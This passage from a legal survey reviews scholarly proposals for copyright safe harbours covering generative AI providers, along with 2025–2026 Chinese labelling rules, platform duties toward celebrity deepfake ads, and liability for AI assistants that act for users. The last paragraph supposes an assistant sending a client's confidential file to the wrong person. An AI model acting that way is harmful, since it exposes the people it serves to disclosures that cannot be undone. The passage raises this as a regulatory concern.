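Several scholars propose new conditions for immunity instead of extending the old ones. In *论生成式人工智能版权侵权“双阶”避风港规则的构建*, Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024) propose a two-stage safe harbour for copyright. A provider could train on works without permission if it disclosed information about its training, respected owners who had reserved their rights, gained no direct financial benefit and contributed to collective compensation. To gain immunity for its output, it would have to handle complaints, remove duplicate works from its data, reduce the model's tendency to memorise, resist users' attempts to extract copies and filter works when owners ask.

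The proposal suits the technology better than notice and removal does, because duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely. Its weak point is the condition about financial benefit. Most commercial developers train models to sell access to them, so almost no developer would qualify for the safe harbour if a court read the condition strictly.

Lin and Guan (2025), in *From Safe Harbours to AI Harbours*, start from the American statute and divide the duties by role. Suppliers of training data would have to disclose where the data came from, while developers and the companies that deploy models would have their own duties. This division would have fitted Tab's position, since Tab controlled its website but not the training of the model behind it. The Guangzhou court divided the duties similarly when it ordered filtering but refused to order changes to the training data.

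*生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* (2024), an article on providers' indirect liability, goes furthest towards a duty to review. It treats the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager, with a duty to check both users' inputs and the model's outputs. A provider that failed in this duty would normally pay only what the main wrongdoer could not, but it would be fully liable alongside that person if it knew or should have known of the infringement. The article also calls for safe harbour exemptions, which would have to be broad to offset such a duty.

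Providers may face similar liability in countries without rules like the Interim Measures. Wu Nan (2025), in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*, uses the Ultraman judgment to examine Japanese law and argues that a provider that neglects its duty of care can itself be the infringer. If so, the Guangzhou court could have reached its result through ordinary negligence principles, without relying on duties set by a regulator.

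### New pressure on platforms in 2025 and 2026

Generative AI has also led the state to expect more of ordinary platforms. Under labelling rules in force since 1 September 2025, AI services must add visible labels and hidden metadata to their output, and platforms that distribute content must check uploads for these marks. This public-law duty raises the Tudou problem again, because a platform whose software has flagged a video as AI-generated may find it harder to claim later that it had no reason to look more closely.

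Official media want platforms to do more. In October 2026, a commentary in the *Economic Daily* (经济日报) argued that platforms could intercept AI videos that imitated the actress Wu Yue and others to sell goods, because the combination of a celebrity's face, a shopping link and an exaggerated sales pitch is easy to recognise. That may be true of crude fakes, but a filter built on those features would also catch genuine endorsements, so the platform would still need to find out whether the celebrity had agreed.

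AI assistants that act for their users raise a different problem, because the harm may come from what they do rather than what they write. In July 2026 *Time Weekly* (时代周报) described assistants that send messages and carry out tasks across several apps, and reported that the Guangzhou Internet Court had heard a case of this kind in April. Zhong Chun of Jinan University told the paper that regulation should move from controlling content to controlling conduct. If an assistant sends a client's confidential file to the wrong person, the file may contain nothing unlawful, and deleting it from the assistant's records will not undo the disclosure.
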